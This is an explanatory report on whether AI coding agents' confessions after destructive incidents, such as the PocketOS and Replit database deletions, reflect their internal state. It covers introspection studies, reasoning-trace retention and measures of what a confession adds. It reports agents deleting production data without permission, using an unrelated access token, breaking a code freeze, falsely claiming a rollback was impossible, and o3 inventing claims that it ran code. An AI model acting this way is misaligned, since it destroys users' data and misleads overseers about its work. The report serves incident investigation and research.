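# What a language model's confession shows about its state when it acted

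## What a model's confession is, and what the dispute is about

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes what text is likely to come next. Chatbots and coding agents run on such models, and coding agents can also execute commands on a user's computer or in a company's cloud account. When one of these systems does damage, the person harmed tends to ask it why. The reply often reads as an admission of guilt, sometimes with a claim about what the system knew, wanted or intended at the time. In this report, a confession is a reply of this kind, and the act is the earlier output or command it refers to. Researchers disagree about whether a confession carries information about the model's state when it acted or is only the kind of text that usually follows an accusation.

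In April 2026, a coding agent wiped the database of PocketOS, a small software company. When the founder asked for an explanation, the agent wrote, "I guessed instead of verifying," according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. This sentence could report that the agent ran no command to check what the deletion would remove. An investigator can settle that from the log, meaning all the prompts, outputs, commands and results that can be read from the run. The sentence could also report something that happened inside the model, for instance that the model computed the command's reach as uncertain and issued the command anyway. The log may hold no trace of that. Or the sentence may report nothing and simply be what a contrite engineer would write in that position.

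Some confessions make claims about what happened inside the model more than others do. In a message reprinted in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026), the PocketOS agent also wrote "I decided to do it on my own", and a list of commands doesn't show a decision. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a plainer admission, quoted in its title, from an agent that had deleted 48,000 files, which someone can confirm or refute by checking the disk.

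### What happens between the act and the confession

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the core of the model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). The tokens w₁ to wₙ are the context, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one of these at random, which is called sampling, then appends it to the context and repeats the calculation. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a low temperature the software nearly always picks the most likely token, and raising the temperature makes it pick unlikely ones more often.

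The network computes the probabilities from the context through many layers of arithmetic, which turn each token into long lists of numbers called activations. Together, the activations make up the model's internal state. If a word like "knew" or "decided" in a confession refers to anything beyond the log, it refers to something in the activations.

Many current models also write a reasoning trace, which is text for their own use before they answer or act. Users often cannot see it. The model samples the tokens in a trace as it samples any others, so the trace is not a direct view of the model's internal state.

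*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines an agent of this type as a model plus a harness, the ordinary code that wraps around the model. The harness builds the prompts, calls the tools, tracks the state of the task and loops until the task ends. So at PocketOS the model produced a command as text and the harness sent it. The harness also determines what is later in the model's context, which need not match the log. The harness may have cut old tool results to save space, or inserted instructions that the investigator never sees.

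The confession comes from a new computation. When the founder typed his question, the harness appended it to the context, and the model began computing probabilities for a reply, one token at a time. No process had been running since the deletion. The new computation could use the text of the run, which now ended with the founder's accusation, and perhaps also some of the numbers from the earlier processing, which the software can store as cached state for use in computing later tokens.

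### The case for plausible text

The first of the two positions is that a confession is the plausible next text after an accusation and should get no more credit than that. In *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, on her blog AI Weirdness, Janelle Shane complains that people, including journalists, ask chatbots why they did something and treat the explanation as meaningful, or take an apology as a sign that the chatbot has reflected on its past and will behave differently. She told ChatGPT that a month earlier it had advised her start-up to hire a giraffe as chief executive. She had invented the conversation, but ChatGPT apologized for it. Live Science added a similar warning to the PocketOS story, saying that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and from the current conversation, and are known to appease the user.

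Shanahan and colleagues supply the theory behind this, describing a chatbot's output as role-play. A chatbot's context normally opens with a description of a character, typically a friendly and helpful assistant. A model that has learned well from human text will continue with whatever someone fitting that description would be expected to write. They add that the role keeps changing as the conversation continues. In the PocketOS case, the context described a polite assistant, a destroyed database and an owner who wanted to know why. Human writing contains many similar scenes, and in most of them the culprit confesses.

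Their best illustration is the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, asks yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. The chatbot names an object that fits all its replies. If the user regenerates that last message, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits them equally well. This could not happen if the chatbot had settled on an object at the start. The final message reads like a report of an earlier choice, but the chatbot never made one.

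This argument needs two qualifications. The 2023 paper concentrates on base models, which have learned only to predict text, whereas the agents that have deleted databases have had a good deal of further training. Shanahan and colleagues also note in a footnote that a chatbot could record its object in a hidden monologue. The chatbot would then have made a choice, and its later answer could depend on it. The game therefore shows that a report of a choice does not prove that a choice was made, but it does not show how often the choice is missing in real cases.

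People who hold the plausible-text view often argue for a weak form of it and then conclude a strong one. The strong form is that a confession never depends on the model's earlier internal state, except through the visible text. The exception is needed because the earlier state produced the act, the act is in the context, and the confession depends on the context. If the strong form is true, altering the activations at the moment of the act while leaving every word of the log unchanged would not change the probabilities the model assigns to possible confessions.

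The weak form is that a confession rarely tells someone who has read the log anything they couldn't have written in advance. It allows that the earlier state may leave some mark on the later words. A single well-controlled experiment could refute the strong form, but testing the weak form takes many confessions, because it is a claim about how often confessions add information and how much they add. Shane's giraffe bears mostly on the weak form. It suggests that models apologize readily, since a model can apologize for something it never did, but it leaves open whether a model that did act would confess in a way that reflects what went on inside it.

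### What would make a confession introspective

The opposing position is that some self-reports do carry such information, so it needs a definition to identify them. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a deliberately lightweight one. A model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism, and if a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. Murray Shanahan co-wrote both this paper and the role-play paper, which suggests that the two positions are more compatible than they seem. The 2025 paper explicitly accepts that a model able to imitate introspection might also be capable of it.

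The definition has two conditions, accuracy and causation, and Comșa and Shanahan's first test case shows why it needs both. They asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which is certainly false. They thought the rest was most likely fabricated too, imitating how human writers describe their work, with no relevant causal link to what the network had done.

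They may have dismissed some of the steps too quickly. Interpretability researchers at Anthropic traced the computation in a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found that it settles on candidate rhyme words before it writes the line that ends in them, which is close to planning a rhyme scheme. This does not show that Gemini's account came from its own process, because a description can match the process by coincidence. Human poets plan rhymes too, and the training text says so. An outsider's sense of what a model could plausibly be doing is therefore a poor guide to whether a report is true, and even an accurate report may not have been caused by the process it describes.

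The other test case was temperature, the sampling setting. When Gemini Pro 1.0 was set to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 2, it estimated that its temperature was relatively low, citing its consistent and focused recent answers. At 1.5, it gave a garbled reply and denied having such a parameter. Comșa and Shanahan also had the model write a sentence about elephants and then judge its temperature from that sentence. They accept correct reports of this type as a minimal case of introspection, because the setting shapes the text, the text enters the context, and the model infers the setting from it.

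Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that a correct self-report can be caused by the state it describes without being introspection. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature, wakes him, shows him the reading and asks whether he has a fever. He answers correctly, and his bodily state caused the answer through the thermometer. Hardly anyone would call that introspection, since the experimenter could read the thermometer just as well. The paper instead requires privileged access, which means the model must get information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

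The clause about computation is necessary because anyone who has the model's weights and the exact context can in principle recompute every activation. With unlimited computing power, an outsider would never be at a disadvantage. But a model might be able to report something about itself that others would need far more computation to extract.

Song and colleagues then tested whether four newer models, two from OpenAI and two from Google, could report their own temperature. They asked each model to write a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and to judge whether its temperature was high or low. The real temperature ranged from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real temperature. A second study compared a model's judgement of its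 own sentence with the judgements of other models that saw the same prompt and sentence. No model did better than chance, and the model that had written the sentence was no more accurate than the others.

This is good evidence against the example that Comșa and Shanahan chose, but weaker evidence about confessions. Temperature acts on the probabilities at the end of the calculation, and the model has no direct access to its value, so a model that fails to report it could still have some ability to report what the network represented earlier in the calculation.

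The two definitions differ on whether "I guessed instead of verifying" counts as introspection. Suppose the model had in fact been uncertain, but wrote the sentence because it could see in its context that no check preceded the deletion. The report is accurate, and the uncertainty helped cause it through the unchecked deletion, so it arguably counts under Comșa and Shanahan's definition. It doesn't count under Song and colleagues' definition, because a person or another model with the same log, and no access to the first model's internal state, could have reached the same conclusion just as easily. Song and colleagues' definition is the better one for an investigator, because a confession that only repeats what the log implies may save some reading time but isn't further evidence.

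Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient, because a model could have a direct causal pathway from an internal state to a report without representing that state as its own. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grow beyond some threshold. The rule would be quite reliable, but it would not monitor anything in the sense they mean. This seems correct as a point about what introspection is, but it matters less for judging a confession. A smoke alarm is useful even though it has no concept of fire. Similarly, a report that is accurate, caused by the internal state and better than an outsider's guess would be useful even if it met no stricter standard.

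There are reasons to expect few such reports, whichever definition is used. The essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* points out that developers do not train models to introspect. In the first and longest phase of training, a model learns to predict text written by others, and knowledge of people helps more with this than knowledge of itself. Nearly every "I" in that text refers to somebody else. A model does not need information about its own activations to predict what follows "when I look inward, I" in an online comment, and it is not obvious why it should start using such information when the speaker's label changes to "assistant". The essay adds that an ability to report one internal state need not extend to others. Even if a model reported its uncertainty well, that would only weakly support its statements about what it had decided or wanted.

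These arguments are about what training rewards, though, and training has previously produced abilities that nobody set out to reward. They justify a lower starting estimate, but experiments are needed to settle the question.

### Next tokens and human memories

A language model produces every output by predicting the next token, including the correct ones, so next-token prediction alone is no reason to dismiss a confession as unrelated to anything that happened. If a model is asked for the port number in a configuration file in its context, its answer will usually be right, because the computation behind its token probabilities drew on that line of the file. Judging a confession therefore requires knowing what its probabilities depended on, which could be the accusation alone, the whole visible run, or also some remnant of the model's internal state when it acted.

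The role-play view has the same limit. An actor who plays a man with a limp may have a sore leg, and it may affect the performance. Calling a confession role-play doesn't show whether a model playing a remorseful assistant similarly has some state resembling remorse that affects what it writes.

Defenders of self-reports also appeal to human memory. A driver explaining why she braked is no longer in the brain state she was in when she braked. She reconstructs it from what she remembers and from what drivers generally do. Courts and doctors still rely on such accounts, with some caution, because what she saw and felt left traces that constrain the reconstruction.

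This comparison is less comforting than it sounds. Singh and colleagues cite Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's classic 1977 work, which found that people often confabulate explanations of their own behaviour. To confabulate is to give a plausible account of one's reasons that was not produced by those reasons. Unlike a liar, the speaker need not know that anything is wrong with the account, which may even happen to be true. Singh and colleagues also cite later research in which people who seemed to be consulting their memories were relying on shallow cues such as familiarity. Comșa and Shanahan note that some philosophers think people generally learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's, by interpreting behaviour.

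So the comparison with people shows that reconstruction doesn't disqualify an account, but not that a model's confession is as good as the driver's account. Hers draws on a trace that the event left in her and that an onlooker doesn't have. The model's most obvious trace is the transcript, which the onlooker can read too. If the stored numbers hold another trace, the model would still have to use it when writing "I guessed", and it may never have learned to do that.

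## Separating what the log shows from what only the model could know

An investigator can check most of the PocketOS agent's confession without deciding whether models introspect, because nearly every claim in it concerns a command, an instruction or an omission, all of which leave a record.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and Live Science dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway, the company's hosting provider, one command that deleted a storage volume. PocketOS had created the token to manage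 web domains and did not know it could delete anything.

The confession contains claims about what the agent did, which rules were in its prompt, what it left undone, and what it thought or intended.

| Kind of claim | The PocketOS agent's words | Where an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| What it did | "I ran a destructive action without being asked" | The command, the user's earlier messages, Railway's records |
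| Which rules it had | "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" | The system prompt and the project's rules file |
| What it left undone | "I didn't check if the volume ID was shared across environments" | The tool calls before the deletion |
| What it thought or intended | "I decided to do it on my own to 'fix' the credential mismatch" | No command or result can settle it; a reasoning trace may help |

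### Checking the PocketOS claims

The command is the easiest part to check. Mahmoud Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives the same command and confirms that the agent took the token from the user's machine. But it describes the target as a production volume, whereas the agent wrote of "deleting a staging volume". Either the agent got this wrong, or it was describing what it had believed the volume to be, in which case an apparent description of the volume is really a claim about the agent's belief. The earlier tool results would show whether anything had labelled the volume as staging.

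Crane, too, was wrong when he wrote that the backups were lost with the volume. Railway later recovered all the data. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen.

Checking the rules the agent cited requires the prompt the model actually received. Crane writes that the rules are "consistent with" Cursor's documented system prompt and his own project rules, which is weaker than finding them in that prompt. The longest rule also doesn't quite fit what the agent did. It forbids destructive commands in git, the program developers use to track versions of their code, but the agent told a hosting provider to delete a volume, which is not a git command. The agent argued that the rule applied anyway because deleting a database is far worse than a force push, which overwrites shared code history. This is a sensible reading of the rule's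 purpose, but the agent may have arrived at it only when writing the confession.

Anyone with the prompt can also check the agent's claim that "I violated every principle I was given", which Crane repeats as if it were a finding. "Every" is probably an exaggeration, since prompts for coding agents cover a lot besides safety. Cursor (2025) quotes instructions from its prompts for OpenAI's coding models about which tools to prefer and when to look for errors in edited files. Nobody has accused the PocketOS agent of breaking rules like those.

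The confession opens with "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!", which Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* takes to be another instruction the agent had received. If so, the word "guess" was already in the prompt when the model wrote its next sentence, "I guessed". A model with that rule and a deleted database in its context would probably write "I guessed" whatever had happened inside it earlier. The statement may still be true, but its wording is not evidence that it came from a memory of a mental state rather than from the rule.

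An investigator needs a complete log to confirm that an agent didn't do something. If the harness cut or failed to record some of the tool calls, the agent may have run a check that doesn't appear in the log. The claim "I didn't read Railway's docs" is hard to verify even with a complete log, which can show that the agent fetched no documentation during the run, but not what the model had learned about Railway in training.

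The two remaining claims are that the agent guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it decided to delete the volume to fix the credential problem. The second is plausible because the deletion followed the credential error, and an outsider reading the log would probably infer the same motive. The first is harder to check from the log, because the commands would be identical whether the model had represented the risk to production and gone ahead (recklessness, in a person) or had never represented it (ignorance).

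Press coverage makes the motive look better supported than it is. Crane writes that the agent decided "entirely on its own initiative" to "fix" the problem, and he puts "fix" in quotation marks, as the confession does. Abdelwahab also writes that the agent decided deletion was a reasonable step. Both accounts agree with the confession, but neither man could observe a decision, and Crane at least had read the confession before he wrote. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* warned readers to treat the details with caution because the chatbot had supplied some of them.

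### The Replit deletion

The same sorting applies to an older case. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out an AI agent from Replit, a platform for building software, when the agent deleted his live production database. SFist (2025) reports that he had ordered a freeze on all code changes. The quotations below come from screenshots he posted, as reported by SFist and Tom's Hardware.

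| Kind of claim | The Replit agent's words | Where an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| What it did | "destroyed all production data" | The database, its backups and the platform's records |
| Which rules it had | "always show all proposed changes before implementing" | The instructions in force that day |
| What it left undone | "ran database commands without permission" | Lemkin's messages before the command |
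| What it thought or intended | "panicked" | The events said to have caused it; the state itself leaves no record in the commands |

The log can partly test the claim that the agent "panicked." In Analytics India Magazine's fuller version, the agent panicked after seeing an empty database and assumed that its command would be safe. If so, the log should show a query that returned no rows before the destructive command. If there is no such query, an investigator can reject the story without knowing anything about the model's internal state. If there is one, the story is more credible, though "panicked" is still only one of several words that would fit between an empty result and a rash command. Many claims about a state of mind include a trigger like this that is worth looking for.

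The agent was wrong about the consequences. Lemkin's posts, which LatestLY reproduces, describe it insisting that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed all versions of the database. He then found that "the rollback did work". California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, also said the company had backups. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start documentation describes a rollback feature that reverts database changes along with everything else, so the documentation would have been a better source than the agent.

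Analytics India Magazine reported that the AI's "own logs confirmed the irreversible deletion". This is an easy mistake, because an agent's chat message claiming that data is unrecoverable is part of the log. But the message proves only that the agent produced it. The evidence about recovery is in the backup system.

Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin saw two possible explanations for the agent's false claim about the rollback: it had made its answer up, or it did not know what recovery options existed. If it did not know, the error is little evidence against its self-reports, since a person can be wrong about whether a file is recoverable and right that she panicked. Still, the agent stated both claims with the same assurance, and the one that could be checked was false. That is a reason to be less confident that it "panicked", and it would be odd to trust the agent more on a claim that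 nobody can check.

### What the model could read when it confessed

Even a claim about thought or intention may only repeat reasons that the model wrote down when it acted and could still read when it confessed. So the investigator has to find out what was in the model's context at the time of the confession. The chat window is a poor guide, because it displays what the product's designers chose to display. The investigator needs the request, which is the exact text the harness sent to the model to obtain the confession.

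If the request contains the full run, with every command and result, the model had about the same information as the investigator. Its account of the commands should then be accurate, because it could look them up.

The model's context may instead contain a summary of earlier events. When a run exceeds the amount of text a model can take in, harnesses use compaction, which replaces older parts of the conversation with a short description. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a version that summarizes older turns and keeps the most recent ones word for word. If the summary contains the phrase "deleted staging volume to resolve credential mismatch", a model that later confesses to this motive may be copying it from the summary. The investigator needs to check when the summary was written and from what, because a summary written after the act is itself a later account.

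Or the request may contain nothing from the run. If the user opened a new session and asked "why did you delete my database?", the model had only the accusation to go on, as ChatGPT did when it apologized for the giraffe that Janelle Shane invented. The first message in the request will usually show whether this happened.

The remaining possibility is that the request included the model's reasoning trace from before the act. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says this is normal in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where the reasoning stays in the conversation history so that Claude can see on later turns why it made its edits and tool calls. A confession based on a retained trace can be good evidence, better than unaided recollection, although the trace can mislead too. But the model is reading text that anyone else with access could read just as well, so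 the confession isn't introspection.

Often nobody but the model has its full reasoning trace. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, developers who use Claude through the API get either a summary of the trace written by a different model or no readable version at all. The full trace travels back and forth in encrypted form, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it for the model. So a model can correctly mention a consideration that appears nowhere in the investigator's log. This would look like privileged access in Song and colleagues' sense, even though the model had only read text that the investigator couldn't read.

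It is unclear whether the model in the PocketOS case could reread its earlier reasoning when it explained the deletion. Anthropic's documentation lists thinking, its name for the reasoning trace, as off by default on Opus 4.6, and Crane doesn't mention whether Cursor had turned it on. If it was on and Cursor passed the traces back, those from all earlier turns would by default have stayed in the model's context, and "I guessed" could be a paraphrase of something it wrote just before the deletion. If it was off, there was no separate trace to read, and the model had to infer its reasons from the commands and any comments it had written between them.

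### When the trace is gone

A model whose earlier trace has been dropped has to reconstruct its reasons from what is still visible. In Cursor's tests, removing the traces from GPT-5-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, reduced performance by 30 per cent. Cursor attributes such losses to the model having to infer its earlier thinking, which leads it to lose track of subgoals or repeat steps. OpenAI found a drop of only 3 per cent for GPT-5 on a different coding test, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the task. Neither figure measures the accuracy of explanations. But a confession also requires the model to infer its earlier thinking, and the 30 per cent result suggests that a model can be poor at recovering its own reasons from the visible record.

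In April 2025, the non-profit research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. OpenAI's o3 had no tool for running code in the conversations Transluce studied, yet it often claimed to have run code and defended the claim in detail when users challenged it. In one conversation, it claimed to have done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro, outside ChatGPT, and copied the numbers into its answer. Transluce suggested that discarded reasoning was one of the causes.

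OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a guide written for o3 and o4-mini, explains that in a multi-step conversation the reasoning tokens are discarded after each turn, while the visible inputs and outputs carry over. Sending the reasoning tokens back does not help, according to a passage from OpenAI's documentation that a developer quotes in *Responses API Context Management*. So when a user asked o3 how it had obtained a number, its context contained the number but not the working behind it. Instead of saying that the working was no longer available, which would have been accurate, o3 gave a story about a laptop.

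The missing trace can't be the whole explanation, though. When o3 first claimed to have run code, it could still read its reasoning from that turn, and it made the false claim anyway. Discarding the trace helps explain why the later excuses were so elaborate and so detached from what had happened.

Anthropic's documentation in late 2026 lists Opus models from 4.5 onwards and Sonnet models from 4.6 onwards, among others, as keeping the reasoning traces of all earlier turns by default. Earlier Opus and Sonnet models, and the small Haiku models up to 4.5, keep only the traces from the current turn, which can include many tool calls and ends when the model finishes its reply. On these older models, the interface strips out all the previous reasoning when the user sends a new message, so asking "why did you do that?" removes the best record of why. An agent running on one of them is therefore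 better placed to explain a mistake before its turn ends than when it is asked about it afterwards.

Keeping traces also depends on the software that calls the model. Willison (2025) quotes a complaint from MiniMax, which develops the M2 model, that many applications don't pass earlier thinking back even when the interface supports it. According to the documentation for Pydantic, a programming toolkit, developers using xAI's Grok models have to switch on a setting to preserve earlier thinking.

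Sometimes the company running the product doesn't know either. On 26 March 2026 Anthropic released a change to Claude Code that should have cleared old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, and Claude kept working, in Anthropic's words, "increasingly without memory of why it had chosen to do what it was doing". Users noticed forgetfulness and odd choices of tool. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April. The bug affected Opus 4.6, but Anthropic reports no effect on the interface that other companies' products use, so it doesn't explain the PocketOS case. A Claude Code user who demanded a confession during those two weeks could have got one from a model that was missing most of its reasoning, and the chat would not have shown this.

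The bill is a partial check on whether hidden reasoning was in the model's context. Anthropic charges for thinking blocks (its term for pieces of the trace) as input only if the model is shown them. If the charged input is much longer than the visible conversation and instructions, the context probably included hidden reasoning.

### The first hour after an incident

After an agent deletes a database, it is better to wait before asking it what happened. A question may cause the interface to strip the trace, and it can push a long session over its limit and trigger compaction. The agent's answer also stays in the context, so every later answer builds on it, and an angry question may lead the agent to admit to something it never did. The agent may also still have access, which is dangerous because, as Abdelwahab observes, an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going and sometimes makes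 things worse while trying to fix it.

1. Revoke the agent's credentials with the provider, from outside the session. Stop any running task, but don't close or reset the session, and don't type anything into it.

2. Ask the provider what is recoverable, and disregard the agent's opinion. Lemkin's agent declared a working rollback impossible, and at PocketOS intact backups merely looked deleted.

3. Export the conversation before restoring anything. Replit's documentation, as The Stack quotes it, warns that a rollback also reverts "AI conversation context", so the step that rescues the data can erase the evidence.

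4. Save the raw requests and responses exactly as they are, including the system prompt, the tool definitions, the rules files as they stood that day and any encrypted reasoning. Record the model's exact name, the thinking settings, the version of the harness and the account. Screenshots are not enough. A developer reported in *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses* that OpenAI's interface refused to release the encrypted reasoning of stored responses after the fact, so a team that wants it may need to have its software save it during every run.

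5. Collect records that the agent did not write, such as the provider's own log of the commands it received, the database's log and the billing figures.

6. Sort the claims in any confession the agent has already volunteered, and check those about actions, rules and omissions against these records.

7. Put questions only to a copy of the session, using the same model and the same account, and leave the earlier messages unedited. On several of Anthropic's recent models, changing an earlier message makes the interface reject the request or, if the developer has chosen this, drop the affected reasoning. Moving to another account can drop it too. So can switching models: Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, cannot read traces from Claude Fable 5.1.

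Asking the model a neutral question about what led to the command is more useful than asking it to print its hidden reasoning. Several of Anthropic's newer models may refuse to print their reasoning, because competitors use similar requests to copy a model's abilities. With a saved copy, the investigator can ask the neutral question many times from the same starting point.

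## How to measure what a confession adds

Suppose an investigator puts the same neutral question to a saved copy of a session 100 times, and in 90 of the answers the model writes that it knew the deletion might reach production. That figure means little unless the investigator also knows how often the model would write this if it had represented no such risk when it acted. The saved copy can't provide that rate, because all 100 answers follow from a single run, in which the model either represented the risk or didn't. The investigator has to estimate the rate from other runs, in which somebody knows whether the model represented the risk.

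Dividing one rate by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

P(C | S) / P(C | not S)

The likelihood ratio P(C | S) / P(C | not S) measures how strongly a confession C supports the claim that the model was in state S when it acted. It divides the probability of the confession if the state held by its probability if the state did not hold. If the ratio is 1, the confession provides no evidence about the state. Likelihood ratios are also commonly used to measure the relevance of evidence at trial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* traces this practice to work by Lempert in 1977.

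An investigator multiplies the ratio by the odds that the state held, as judged before hearing the confession, to get the updated odds. In an invented example, the other evidence gives a 30 per cent chance that the state held, or odds of 30 to 70. If the model confesses in 90 per cent of the runs where the state held and 80 per cent of the runs where it did not, the ratio is 1.125, and the confession raises the probability only to about 33 per cent. If the rates are 90 and 10 per cent, the ratio is 9, and a confession with the same wording raises the probability to about 79 per cent.

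When a model confesses as readily as in the 90-and-80 case, a failure to confess is stronger evidence than a confession. The model fails to confess in 10 per cent of the runs where the state held and 20 per cent of the runs where it didn't, so a failure halves the odds that the state held and lowers the probability from 30 per cent to about 18.

The ratio can also fall below 1, in which case a confession makes what it admits less likely to be true. WhyDoMath's *The Interrogator's Fallacy* credits Robert Matthews with the point that, in some circumstances, a human suspect's confession makes it more likely that they are innocent. This happens when innocent people are more likely than guilty ones to confess under the kind of interrogation used. The same would be true of a model if training had made it quick to apologize for honest mistakes and good at hiding deliberate ones. Only measuring how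 often a model confesses in each case can show whether it behaves this way.

The ratio is informative only if C and S are both specific. A model may say "I'm sorry" after nearly every accusation, whatever happened, so C should be a particular claim made in reply to a particular question. S should be the model's state at the time of the act, because the question may change that state. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, found that asking eight models to rate states such as happiness shifted those states, and that the ratings followed the state after the question much more closely than the state before it.

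### Holding the log fixed

Even a high ratio may be no use to someone who has read the log. Suppose an agent deleted a volume in each of 100 runs. In 50 of them, a tool result just before the deletion included a warning that production was using the volume. The model represented the risk in 40 of the runs with a warning and 10 of the runs without one. When asked later, it confessed to having known in 90 per cent of the runs with a warning and 10 per cent of the others, whether or not it had represented the risk.

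| | Model had represented the risk | Model had not |
|---|---|---|
| Warning in the log | 40 runs, 36 confessions | 10 runs, 9 confessions |
| No warning | 10 runs, 1 confession | 40 runs, 4 confessions |
| All runs | 50 runs, 37 confessions (74%) | 50 runs, 13 confessions (26%) |

Over all the runs, the ratio is 74 to 26, or about 2.8. But the model confesses in 90 per cent of warned runs and 10 per cent of unwarned runs, with or without the state, so the ratio within each group is 1. The warning makes both the state and the confession more likely, so the two are correlated across all the runs even though the state does not affect what the model later writes.

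An investigator who has seen the warning should therefore put the probability at 80 per cent and keep it there after the confession. Multiplying the odds by 2.8 would raise it to 92 per cent, which counts the warning twice. The mistake is larger in a run without a warning. Of the 50 confessions in the table, 37 (74 per cent) are true, but only one of the five from runs without a warning is true.

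Totals can also hide a real connection. In the same 100 runs, the model might instead confess in 40 per cent of warned runs when the state was present and 10 per cent when it was absent. In the runs without a warning, those rates might be 90 and 60 per cent. The overall confession rate would then be 50 per cent both with and without the state, so the ratio would be 1 and the confession would seem uninformative. But the ratio would be 4 within the warned runs and 1.5 within the others.

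The quantity that avoids both mistakes is the conditional mutual information between the confession and the state, given the log:

I(C; S | L) = H(S | L) − H(S | L, C)

C and S are as before, and L is the log. H is uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(S | L) is the uncertainty about the state that remains after reading the log, and H(S | L, C) is what remains after also reading the confession. In the table, the state is present in half of the runs, so the uncertainty starts at 1 bit. The confession on its own would remove about 0.17 bits. Knowing whether there was a warning removes 0.28 bits, leaving 0.72, and the confession then removes nothing more. This measure is an average over all the runs, whereas the likelihood ratio is calculated for one confession.

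In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea to the explanations models give for their answers. One of their quiz questions is where to keep mushrooms fresh, and the answer is "refrigerator". The sentence "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" looks like an explanation but only joins the question to the answer, so they call it vacuous. They trained one model to predict the answer from the vacuous sentence alone and another to predict it from that sentence plus a real explanation. An explanation's score is the log-probability the second model gives the answer minus the log-probability the first gives it. Two older measures had given vacuous sentences high scores, because a sentence containing the answer makes the answer easy to predict.

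"I deleted the volume without checking" is vacuous in this sense when the log already shows a deletion and no check. Chen and colleagues measure how well an explanation supports an answer, so a good excuse for a wrong answer can score well. A plausible motive for a deletion would also score well, whether or not it was the real one. When the method is used on confessions, the two trained models should therefore predict the earlier state instead of the act, which requires runs in which that state is known.

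### When the log is complete

The table records only whether each log contains a warning. Two warned runs could have different states because the rest of their text differed. Let L be the complete sequence of tokens the model processed, and suppose the investigator also has the model's weights. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, in the standard design, the activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that position. Sampling is random, but the tokens it produces are in L, so the investigator could recompute the state the model was in when it acted.

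So H(S | L) is zero before the model confesses, and I(C; S | L) must be zero too. This holds whether the confession is fabricated or comes from a perfectly honest model with perfect introspection, and it would hold even for a recording of the activations themselves. The measure therefore can't distinguish good confessions from bad ones if the log is complete.

Nikolaou and colleagues' main result goes in the opposite direction, from activations back to text. They prove that, for almost all settings of a model's weights, two different texts never produce exactly the same final state, and they found no exception in billions of comparisons on six models. Given the activations from one layer at every position, their algorithm reconstructs the text exactly. For someone with the weights and unlimited computing power, the text and the activations therefore hold the same information.

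This argument has some gaps in real investigations. The log may lack a hidden reasoning trace or the system prompt, and a confession could reflect either. The same tokens can also produce slightly different activations. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a server processes several users' requests together, and that the number it handles at once can change the order in which it adds numbers, and so the rounding. A confession could in principle add information about these differences, but rounding error is a weak basis for defending confessions.

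### What a limited reader can use

The better reply is that nobody reading a confession has unlimited computing power. Crane didn't have the weights of the model that deleted his database. Even someone who had them would have an enormous set of numbers and no agreed way to tell from them whether the model knew or guessed.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a definition of information that takes such limits into account. In their example, someone intercepts an opponent's encrypted messages. By the usual definition, due to Claude Shannon, the messages are highly informative about the opponent's plans, because with infinite computation one could decrypt them. To an interceptor who can't break the code they are useless. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information by how much it improves the predictions of a limited set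 of predictors, which they call V. Applied to a confession, and made conditional on the log as Chen and colleagues do with explanations, the definition becomes:

I_V(C → S | L) = H_V(S | L) − H_V(S | L, C)

H_V is the average surprise that remains for the best predictor in V, where surprise is high when the predictor gave the truth a low probability. If V contains every possible function, H_V is Shannon's measure, and a confession adds no information to a complete log. The confession may add information if V is limited to what a human engineer or another language model could work out from the text.

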